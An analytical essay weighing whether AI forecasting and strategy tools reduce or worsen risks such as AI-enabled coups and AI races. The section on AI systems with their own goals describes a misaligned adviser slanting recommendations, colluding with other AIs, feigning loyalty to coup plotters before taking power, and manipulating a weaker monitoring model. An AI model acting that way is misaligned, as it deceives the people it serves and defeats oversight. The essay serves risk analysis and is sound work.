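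Confidential negotiation would help the firms reach their agreement without leaving emails for an investigator to find. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests already organise more easily than the public does. It also worries that automated enforcement could replace reputation and other social pressures that now encourage people to behave well.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could seize power with AI that outperforms top human experts. One danger is exclusive access to superhuman planning, which a few people could use to find legal loopholes, form alliances and gradually remove checks on their power, with an innocent explanation for each step. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress became very fast, a few months could be an enormous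 lead.

Governments might also get strategic tools before the public does. A commenter on one of Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum posts worries that an authoritarian government could use better strategic insight to make its power permanent. It wouldn't need to mislead anyone, and the public might never learn that the technology existed.

A coup also depends on what people believe about each other, because soldiers who oppose it may give in if they think everyone else has. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most of a country's military relies on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody seriously resists. If the officers had consulted several independent advisers, they would have got conflicting answers and might have realised that something was wrong.

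All of this requires AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. AI has improved a great deal since then but is probably still worse than the best human forecasters at the "what if" questions that planning depends on.

### AI systems with goals of their own

A misaligned AI system could exploit the same tools without hacking them if people already asked it for advice and let it negotiate for them. If it slanted one recommendation in a hundred, a single user would be unlikely to notice, but a million recommendations would include 10,000 slanted ones. Several such systems could also make deals with each other while supposedly bargaining for people.

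Forethought warns that AI with a secret loyalty to one person could mislead that person's opponents about technical and strategic questions. A misaligned system could do the same for its own purposes. It could also pretend to be loyal to a coup leader, help the coup succeed and then take power itself.

One safeguard is to have an older, simpler model repeat the work, and to investigate when the two models' results differ. Many negotiation and forecasting tools may work well without the most advanced AI, but a successful long-term deception would probably require a more capable system. The safeguard fails if both models have the same blind spots, which is a serious concern because different models often make similar errors. It could also fail if the stronger model learned to manipulate the weaker one.

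### When other people can stop a schemer

Forethought argues that if many people have similar analyses, it becomes much harder to manipulate a story or exploit what others don't know. For example, a town negotiating with a company would bargain much better if it knew what the company had paid elsewhere. But this only works if people trust the analysis and know that others have seen it too. They also need independent sources, or a single hacked or mistaken system could mislead them all.

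Some evidence from prediction markets suggests that an advantage shrinks when others get similar tools. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the market Kalshi. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. Politics may correct errors more slowly than a market does, since nobody earns an immediate profit by exposing a bad plan.

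Having many watchers helps if they look in different ways. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of spotting a plot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The chance is lower if they all rely on the same AI. If better planning by the schemer cut each watcher's chance to 0.5%, the chance that anyone spotted the plot would fall to 22%. Someone who spots the plot must also be able to do something about it.

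Another commenter on Lizka's post points out that checking a plan often takes less work than making one. Finding a set of legal changes that would let a president ignore the courts could take a huge search, while reading a proposed law to see whether it weakens the courts is easy. This favours the defenders if they can see most of the plan and know what to look for.

A schemer can remove that advantage by splitting the plan into harmless-looking pieces. At $8 per check, examining 200 new rules one at a time would cost $1,600, examining every pair about $159,000, and examining every group of three more than $10 million. Defenders can avoid most of these checks if they have a good idea of which rules might be dangerous together.

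The commenter adds that people harmed by a secret deal have a strong incentive to block it, if they can foresee it and organise. But if a four-firm cartel costs a million customers $10 each, the firms gain an average of $2.5 million each, while no customer has much reason to spend even $8 investigating. A competition agency with enough computing power could investigate on everyone's behalf.

Broad distribution therefore requires more than cheap subscriptions. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, and the public to benefit mostly through them, for example when journalists use the tools. The people who check the powerful need good tools and the money to run them. Forethought recommends sharing strategic AI with the public where possible. If that is too dangerous, it recommends giving access to many people inside the AI companies, to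 their auditors, and to both the executive and legislative branches of government.

Ordinary forecasting is already fairly widely distributed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish the performance of systems built by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind from that of superforecasters, so no single company controlled the best forecasts. Distributing more powerful planning tools is a good way to keep a few people from having too much power, but it would also give the tools to criminals, so it is a poor remedy for dangers that any small group could cause.

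### Informed leaders and an informed public

A hypothetical coup shows why it matters who gets a forecast. A general would attempt the coup only if he thought it had a better than even chance of success. The true chance is 70% in one-third of situations and 10% in the rest, so the average is 30%, and without a forecast he would not try. With a perfect forecast, he could identify the situations where the chance is 70% and would try then. If the public also had the forecast, it could take precautions in those situations that cut the chance to 40%, which is too low for him to try.

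| Who sees the forecast | Chance of a successful coup if the general would otherwise hold back | Chance if the general is overconfident and would otherwise try anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 30% |
| Only the general | 23% | 23% |
| Only the public | 0% | 20% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Without a forecast, a realistic general never attempts a coup. With a private forecast, he tries in the one-third of situations where a coup would probably work, and he succeeds in 70% of those. The same forecast restrains an overconfident general by showing him when he would probably fail. If the public sees it too, neither general has a good enough chance to try. Forethought similarly suggests that many leaders might consider seizing power only if they noticed a clear opportunity, so precautions that remove those opportunities could prevent most attempts.

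The public needs some way to respond, such as courts, elections, strikes or soldiers who refuse orders. Forethought warns that AI could weaken several of these by replacing workers and soldiers. People who had lost these options might see a coup coming and be unable to stop it. An accurate forecast that the coup would succeed could discourage them from resisting.

Giving leaders better information helps most when a danger threatens them too. A president who learns that an AI system might escape human control has a selfish reason to stop it, and can act on secret evidence. When leaders would gain from something that harms everyone else, informing the public and the institutions that oversee those leaders matters more. But an informed public can also make leaders more reckless. Voters who learn that a rival country is about to overtake theirs in AI may demand a race that their leaders would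 have preferred to avoid.

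## General arguments that better reasoning helps on balance

Examples alone won't settle whether better reasoning helps overall, because an informed public can restrain a general or push a president into a race. Supporters also give general arguments that would apply to almost any reasoning tool. If one of these arguments is sound, a funder could back such tools without first working out how each might backfire.

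### Catastrophe as an avoidable mistake

Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought, which blamed most of the risk on "unforced errors", has three premises:

- Almost nobody with power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out.
- Many powerful people underestimate the risk.
- If they judged it correctly, they would avoid most of it.

Finnveden concludes that better reasoning would prevent most such catastrophes. He says his estimate of the probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal judgement, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

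Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote Forethought's programme for AI tools, similarly thinks that even partisan AI advisers could have greatly improved COVID-19 policy. Schools kept their windows shut because people overlooked ventilation, and no political party gains when its voters die. But a school can open its windows whatever other schools do, while an AI company that stops development alone may just let a rival take the lead.

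By September 2026, some of the people building AI did not underestimate the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so companies can take some action alone. But Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that no company could credibly slow down by itself, so the companies wanted a neutral party to check that everyone was slowing down at the same time.

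Governments have the same problem with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

A better estimate of the risk might not change Bessent's mind. Suppose a government rates winning the race safely at 100 and an AI takeover at 0, and is sure that it will win if it races. If it rates a rival's safe victory at 80, it will race only when the risk of takeover is below 20%. If it rates a rival's safe victory at 20, it will race at any risk below 80%.

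Finnveden recognises this problem and worries about races in which losing to a rival looks about halfway between winning and takeover, or 50 on this scale. He expects a government to stop races between its own companies if it sees a significant risk. He is also fairly optimistic that an international race would stop if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more.

Some well-known estimates are already close to that. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk's as up to 20%. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Finnveden's argument is consistent with the race continuing, because it assumes that everyone involved agrees, and some don't. President Trump, for example, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according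 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The benefit of better understanding therefore depends on how much of the risk one company or government could remove alone, for example by running a cheap safety test it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose better reasoning removes three-quarters of that portion of the risk. It might still leave the risk from racing unchanged, or increase it by half by making the prize for winning look larger.

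| Share of the risk that single actors could remove alone | Total risk if racing is no worse | Total risk if racing becomes half as dangerous again |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Falls by 60% | Falls by 50% |
| 50% | Falls by 38% | Falls by 13% |
| 20% | Falls by 15% | Rises by 25% |

If better reasoning didn't make races any safer, it could halve the total risk only if more than two-thirds of that risk came from mistakes that single actors could correct. Finnveden's estimate is easier to believe if better understanding also helps to end races.

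A company can fully understand a danger and still accept it, because it keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned about AI.

Better reasoning might also lower people's estimates of the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and specialists months to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes the organisers, who were puzzled that the two groups didn't converge after exchanging millions of words. If the superforecasters were right, good reasoning would make many leaders less afraid. But the same superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3%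 chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. They may have underestimated the danger because they expected AI to be less capable.

### Cautious AI advisers as an offramp

AI advisers might help people coordinate to stop dangerous AI development if nobody can stop alone. Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* imagines advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and that have enough in common for people to rely on each other's advisers. If a runaway process of AI building better AI is dangerous, these advisers would warn against it, and humanity could act on the warning together. Goldhaber doesn't want developers to build this warning into the advisers, because people would then have no reason to trust it.

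In one of his scenarios, almost everyone has such an adviser. The advisers explain that most people would lose from a runaway process and that other people are getting similar advice. A large majority then knows that it is a majority, which puts much more pressure on governments than an opinion poll would. In the other scenario, governments consult advisers, which help them understand each other's likely moves and suggest ways to check that an agreement is being kept.

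This could turn a race into a stag hunt, where each side is willing to hold back if it expects the other to. But advice can't do this if a government would rather win alone than stop together. An honest adviser to that government would recommend racing, and so would its rival's adviser. Bessent's remark that China won't pause leaves open that the United States would pause if China did, in which case the offramp could work. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests the United States would race anyway, and then the offramp probably wouldn't work.

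Goldhaber also worries about fragmentation. Different models may give different advice, and their users may tolerate different levels of risk. Some groups might then follow cautious advice while others race ahead, which would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a little disagreement between advisers could leave AI labs unsure what advice their rivals received. Suppose five labs consult separate advisers, and each adviser has an independent 90% chance of recommending restraint. A lab whose own adviser recommends restraint can be only 66% sure (0.9⁴) that the other four labs received the same advice. If all five advisers used the same evidence and methods, the lab could be almost certain, but one mistake could then mislead all five. Advisers therefore need enough in common for rivals to predict each other, and enough independent checking to catch shared errors. Goldhaber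 hopes that new scientific institutions and structured debates between advisers could provide both.

He lists other reasons for doubt, including AI companies' strong incentive to make their models play down catastrophic risks. He also thinks developers may take much longer to build trustworthy advisers than cleverer ones.

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (Wei Dai, 2026) proposes making AI systems better at high-level strategy, so that they recognise the danger of improving themselves and help people arrange a global pause. Dai warns that this could backfire if the systems are misaligned, because better strategy would also help them take over. A commenter adds that many people already see that building superintelligence now is unwise, but cannot coordinate the world. AI advisers might have more influence than those people, especially if rival governments already used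 them every day.

### What leaders already know

Another reply is that leaders already know AI is valuable, which is the information most likely to start a race. So most of what they still have to learn is about AI's dangers and how to reduce them, and learning this should encourage restraint.

Events in 2026 partly support this. By early September, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were talking about the arrival of AGI. Early in the year, Amodei had written that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was untenable, partly because of its enormous economic and military value. By September he was calling for a slowdown, though AI looked no less valuable.

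However, leaders can know that AI is valuable without knowing how valuable. They don't know whether a lead of a few months would become permanent, how quickly AI could improve itself without human help, or whether a winner could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Good research could calm a race by showing that a small lead would fade, or intensify it by showing that the lead would last. Many governments without a leading AI company may not yet share the American and Chinese governments' belief that AI is valuable.

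News about remedies isn't always calming either. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately, so there is a lot to learn about how to do it. But a new safety method can also make racing look safe enough to be worthwhile, as a lower estimate of the danger did in the two-lab example. The reply is therefore reasonable for a public report to Washington on AI's dangers, but much weaker for a tool that also estimates the military value of a lead and is available to every government.

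### Whether ignorance keeps the peace

Critics of better forecasting have to compare it with what people would believe without it, which may be worse. The United States hurried to build missiles because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Supporters of better forecasting conclude that ignorance doesn't prevent races and sometimes causes them.

The political scientist James Fearon gave a general version of this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer, but they may fail to find it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. If shared evidence convinces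 them that the chances are even, each expects only 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40.

But Fearon also showed how states that understand their situation perfectly can go to war. Suppose one of them learns that its chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20% by next year. Its rival could expect 70 from war at that point, so it would offer the declining state at most 30. The declining state can expect 40 by fighting now. Unless the rival can commit to a better offer, learning the truth gives the declining state a reason to attack. A country that learns it is about to lose an AI race could face this choice.

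Ignorance about a rival's strength can start a conflict. But ignorance can also prevent a conflict when people don't foresee a change in strength, or prevent a race when they don't know a technology's value. Nobody could race to build an atomic bomb, for example, before physicists knew that uranium atoms split. Supporters of better collective reasoning are right that false beliefs aren't safe by default, but this is a reason to correct particular false beliefs, such as overestimates of a rival's progress.

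### Correction before an irreversible step

Supporters can also argue that any harm from better reasoning tools should be temporary. People who reason well will notice when a tool is causing harm and change it, and better tools will help them notice sooner.

People have used science to find and address a problem that science helped create. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to phase them out. But the treaty came 13 years after the warning, when the ozone layer could still recover.

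The outcome depends on whether the correction arrives before an irreversible step. Suppose each has a constant chance of happening each month. If the correction takes an average of C years and the irreversible step an average of I years, the chance that the correction comes first is I/(I + C).

| Average time until a correction | Average time until an irreversible step | Chance that the correction comes first |
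|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 80% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 80% |

If AI shortens the time until an irreversible step from four years to one, people have to correct mistakes four times as fast to have the same odds of fixing them in time.

AI could speed up corrections too. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that automated research will bring strong reasoning tools much sooner. But it notes that relying on human judgement slows progress disproportionately as machines take over the other work. For example, an AI system could produce 100 improved forecasting tools in a week, while people might need months to decide which ones to trust.

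People must also want to make the correction. A commenter on Forethought's essay about AI's effects on reasoning points out that people who feel threatened often care more about belonging to a group than about being accurate. The Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, so even decisive news can fail to stop a project with enough momentum. Finnveden suggests acting early, because people are more willing to support a new method for finding the truth while they still expect it to agree with them. Rivals could, for example, choose the tests for dangerous AI before anyone knows whose model will fail.

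The self-correction argument works well for an overconfident forecasting service, since people can see its errors and stop using it, but not for a published training method, which can't be withdrawn once other developers know it.

### Education, science and a short race

Someone could also object that if the danger of backfire were a good reason to oppose reasoning tools, it would also have been a good reason to oppose schools, science and a free press. Those have done far more good than harm, so the case against the tools must be flawed.

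The objection works against anyone who claims that ignorance is generally safer. But most critics worry about a few years in which competitors may make irreversible decisions, and a good average over centuries is weak evidence about such a period. If science makes people 2% richer every year, they will be about 52 times as rich after 200 years. A disaster that destroys a fifth of their wealth still leaves them about 42 times as rich, but one that kills everyone leaves nothing. Historians can also only study a world in which no such disaster has happened, so they can't tell from the historical record how likely one was.

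Someone can support science on the whole and still want to hold back part of it. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed.

But the focus on a short period also limits what critics can object to. They have little reason to oppose teaching schoolchildren statistics this year, since it will hardly affect an AI race that will be over in five years. Their argument applies mainly to tools that could quickly change what leaders believe or what developers can build. They also have to show that people would do better during those years without the tools, and neither side can settle this from the history of science.

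### When nobody can tell whether an action will help

Each general argument depends on facts that are hard to establish, such as whether governments would race anyway. Someone who has weighed all the arguments may still not know whether a tool would do good or harm, a situation philosophers call cluelessness.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This looks like a good deed, but Adolf Hitler is one of her distant descendants. Almost any action could have vast consequences that nobody can foresee, so Lenman argued that consequences can't be the only basis for judging actions.

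In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves replied that many of these cases, which she called simple cluelessness, are harmless. Someone who helps an old person across a road delays the traffic slightly, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. But we have no more reason to expect this change to produce a tyrant than to prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and we can judge the act by its known benefit.

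Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, a forecasting service might stop a reckless race or start one between careful rivals. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out.

Greaves suggests representing this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities. Suppose a forecasting service will do 60 units of good if it helps and 40 units of harm if it backfires, and a donor thinks any chance of helping between 30% and 60% is reasonable. The service's expected value is then anywhere from −10 to 20. A cautious donor might refuse to fund it because of the worst case. Another might pick a best guess of 45%, which gives an expected value of 5, and pay for the service. A third might follow a rule called maximality, which permits any choice unless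 some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Here, it permits either paying or refusing.

Maximality can be very permissive. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that it may not even require a donor to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children, once the donor considers everything that might follow from saving lives. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin and colleagues suggest instead that people can set aside the consequences they are clueless about and act on the rest. This would favour a tool with clear immediate benefits, but someone mainly concerned about an AI race would have to set aside the tool's effect on that race.

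The donor may also have better options than paying for the whole service or none of it. Suppose a small trial costs 2 units, never raises a false alarm, and lets the donor stop before the service does any harm.

| Choice | Expected value if the chance of helping is 30% | Expected value if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the service at once | −10 | 20 |
| Run a trial that catches every harmful case | 16 | 34 |
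| Run a trial that catches half of them | 2 | 26 |

At every probability in the donor's range, even the weaker trial is better than either paying at once or refusing, so a donor who follows maximality should choose it. A trial that caught only a third of the harmful cases would be worse than refusing if the chance of helping were 30%. A trial can show within months whether forecasts mislead their users. It is much less likely to show whether those forecasts would start a race in five years' time, and it may itself affect the race if rivals hear about it.

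Refusing also has consequences, though the table gives it a value of 0. If careful builders stay away, leaders will still consult some AI system, and its developer may have had no reason to make it cautious or honest. A donor who waits until the long-run effects are clear is also making a choice without knowing whether it is the better one.

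## Choosing tools that favour understanding and caution over speed

A donor who can't tell whether reasoning tools do good overall can still prefer some of them to others. People who worry about dangerous technologies have considered this kind of choice for more than twenty years, and they usually advise developing protective technologies first.

### Differential development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be ready before many groups could build the weapons.

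Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another: it can make the dangerous technology safer, defend people against its effects, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. The order in which technologies arrive is what matters in their account.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. He counts Community Notes among these technologies, but points out that people agree much less about who the attacker is in a dispute over facts than in a computer break-in.

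Most reasoning tools can be used to cause harm as well as to prevent it. A good forecast of how a rival would respond could help a diplomat avoid a war, but it could also help a general who wants to start one. A vaccine, by contrast, is protective almost regardless of who uses it.

### Finnveden's three comparisons

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden blames most AI risk on unforced errors. He suggests comparing what an AI system is good at with its other abilities, and makes three such comparisons.

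He wants AI to be much better at persuading people of truths than at persuading them of anything at all. Suppose an adviser argues for true and false claims equally often. If it convinces people of 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, only 53% of the claims they accept are true. If it convinces them of 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it is less persuasive, but 80% of the claims they accept are true.

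Finnveden also wants AI to be better at understanding the world than at building new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes programming, AI research, biology and robotics. For example, before anyone has an AI that can invent methods for altering viruses, a health ministry would like one that can predict whether publishing such a method will lead to an attack. He suspects that it is better for understanding to come first, but he isn't confident.

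Finally, he compares the knowledge people can draw out of an AI system with the knowledge it can use for its own ends. An AI trained to predict share prices might form many powerful ideas about the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions. If it had goals of its own, it could use those ideas to surprise the developers. Even a harmless system of this kind would be much more useful for goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, than for goals that aren't.

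These comparisons protect against accidents and misuse better than against races. In the two-lab game, the labs started racing when they learned what the prize was worth, even though they hadn't invented anything. Similarly, if an AI told a government how much a military lead was worth, Finnveden's list would class that advice as understanding, because it is geopolitical strategy, but it could still start a race.

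### Why understanding and building might come apart

Developers can favour understanding only if they can improve it without improving building just as much. Finnveden gives four reasons to think they can:

- Builders usually get better feedback. A program runs or crashes today, but a policy may take years to fail.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make in engineering, and more useful there. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a treaty will hold.
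- Technology divides more neatly into specialised parts. Someone can improve a battery without knowing how the car's brakes work, whereas someone predicting the effects of an export ban needs to know about factories, trade law and domestic politics all at once.
- Politics distorts judgement less in engineering. People who want to understand society often have to notice and correct their own political biases.

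He admits that all four have exceptions. Weather forecasting, for example, is a form of understanding with daily feedback and excellent mathematical models.

All four reasons also suggest that building will move ahead by default. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forethought attributes part of coding agents' success to this automatic checking. The gap can show up within a single model. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

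### Two tests of AI as a safety researcher

Two results from August 2026 show how much quick checking matters within a single field, AI safety research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten common faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on three to five safety tests, and tried again. The researchers kept one more test hidden and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

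The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring made this worse, because a method got zero overall if even one safety test didn't improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that zero might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. But for anyone who wants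 the faults repaired, being able to make 150 attempts and score them reliably is a real advantage.

The other result concerns judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the other models, including some of the best at working as agents, scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

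*TASTE* is a noisy measure of judgement, though. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score five points above or below 50%, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having them discuss their disagreements and keeping only the pairs with confident labels and clearly different scores. The labels record what researchers liked, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

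Part of the gap may come from how the models approach the task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Better instructions or training might correct that fairly quickly.

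### Where the dividing line falls

Other tests of research judgement, often called research taste, mostly fit the same pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), where models design experiments and get feedback on them, the best model beat the expert baseline.

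*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, written by models from papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the models' more original ideas, those that no human paper resembled. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had models propose and rank 415 small experiments, then had another system attempt them all. The models' top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well.

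So AI's abilities are uneven, but the difference is between questions whose answers are known quickly and those whose answers take a long time. Finnveden counts forecasting as understanding, yet AI now matches the best people at forecasting events a few months away, because the outcomes are soon known. Most people would also count safety research as understanding, and agents did very well at the part of it that is scored.

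Companies will probably improve anything that can be scored quickly, so funders who want to favour understanding should support work that can't be. Finnveden suggests scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are, and methods for getting an AI to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answer. He expects these to help understanding more than building because builders already have good feedback.

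AI companies lack research judgement too. An AI that could pick the most promising safety experiment could probably also pick the most promising experiment for making AI more powerful, and Kanke's experiments came from ordinary language research. Baig and colleagues got better labels by having researchers argue in pairs before giving their final scores, a method that would work in any field. Teaching AI good judgement could therefore speed up the arrival of powerful AI much more than building a fact-checker would, and a funder should count the lost preparation time as a downside.

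Turning more safety problems into scored tasks is safer. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the forum user frmsaul (2026) points out that AI companies already do this for research that makes AI more capable, and wants safety researchers to build more such tests. Even an untrusted AI can work on these tasks, because anyone can check the result. People would still have to choose carefully which scores to raise. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single safety test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

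### When a push lasts

A donor who pays for a safer tool may change nothing if a company releases the same tool a month later or a better model makes it obsolete. Finnveden advises against work that companies already have huge incentives to do, such as making AI agents more capable in general. He also advises against methods that depend on hand-written human knowledge, because methods that use more computing power tend to overtake them, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson.

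Many current forecasting bots may become obsolete as AI improves. The Cassi AI system that led ForecastBench works through a fixed series of steps, but Finnveden expects future systems to move freely between different kinds of reasoning without being told to. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning replaced. It thinks good datasets are more likely to stay useful than software written around a particular model.

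One of Finnveden's favourite ideas in 2024 was to have AI systems write forecasting questions about tomorrow's newspaper, forecast the answers and mark each other's work. More computing power would produce more questions to learn from, so better models would make the method stronger. But forecasting companies have since begun training their own models to predict events, so this work is less neglected now.

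Long-range forecasting remains harder to improve, because it can take ten years to find out which method works. Finnveden suggests training a model only on text written before a certain date, then testing how well different ways of reasoning predict what came later. A model that knew nothing after 2010 could forecast 2020. Developers would have to plan for this before an expensive training run and remove old web pages that were updated after the cutoff. People already know what happened in the last ten years, so experiments on whether AI's arguments lead them towards the truth have to use questions about the real future, and the experiments need to start early.

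A short lead is enough if it comes at the right time. If a donor releases a tool six months before a company would have released something similar, and one crucial decision is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years, there is a 10% chance (6/60) that the decision falls within those six months. With a lead of only two months, the chance falls to about 3%. If the donor knows that the decision will come within two years, the chance for a six-month lead rises to 25%. Forethought thinks companies might take a year or two to fill a gap, which would be long enough to matter.

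Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole groups of technologies. In one future it describes, AI changes very little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, and governments face it with much the same institutions as today. In another, AI first becomes part of how people find information and make decisions, so they understand their situation much better when more dangerous systems arrive. Forethought wants to make the second future more likely by speeding up reasoning tools that contribute little to superintelligence. It warns that these tools could also mislead people if their builders are careless.

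### When AI builds the tools

Automated research will change which contributions last. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that weak models used to be the main limit on reasoning tools, and that many useful tools now only need someone to build them. Once AI can do that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. A tool that a donor pays programmers to write today may soon cost very little to build.

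Trust and reliable standards will be harder to establish for tools that aid understanding than for forecasting tools. A forecasting tool can earn trust through its record, which also helps its developers tell when a change has improved it, but a tool that clarifies philosophical ideas has no such record. If its developers train it on what readers find helpful, it may learn to give satisfying but wrong explanations. Forethought worries that people could then make enormous decisions on false grounds, such as handing the future to digital minds that aren't conscious.

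Forethought therefore suggests collecting things that people can only produce at human speed, such as examples of wise decisions or recordings of researchers' discussions. It also suggests that organisations with good motives and little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost much less than building their own. Evaluation looks like the best use of a small budget, since an evaluator can keep testing new tools after the first ones are obsolete.

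### Speeding up good tools or slowing down bad ones

Bostrom's original proposal included slowing dangerous technology down, but Forethought focuses mostly on speeding up good tools. It thinks this is easier because one group can build a tool without anyone else's agreement, while a slowdown fails if another developer fills the gap. It also thinks this is more cooperative, since delaying a technology hurts people who want it, and nearly everyone welcomes a beneficial tool.

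The AI companies appealed for outside help in 2026, which supports the claim that slowing down is hard. But employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* together, so a slowdown can attract a broad coalition too.

Being able to act alone helps a mistaken group build a harmful tool as much as it helps a careful group build a good one. The unilateralist's curse applies to releasing tools as well as to publishing results. Forethought's claim that nearly everyone will support beneficial tools assumes that people can recognise them, which critics of reasoning tools dispute.

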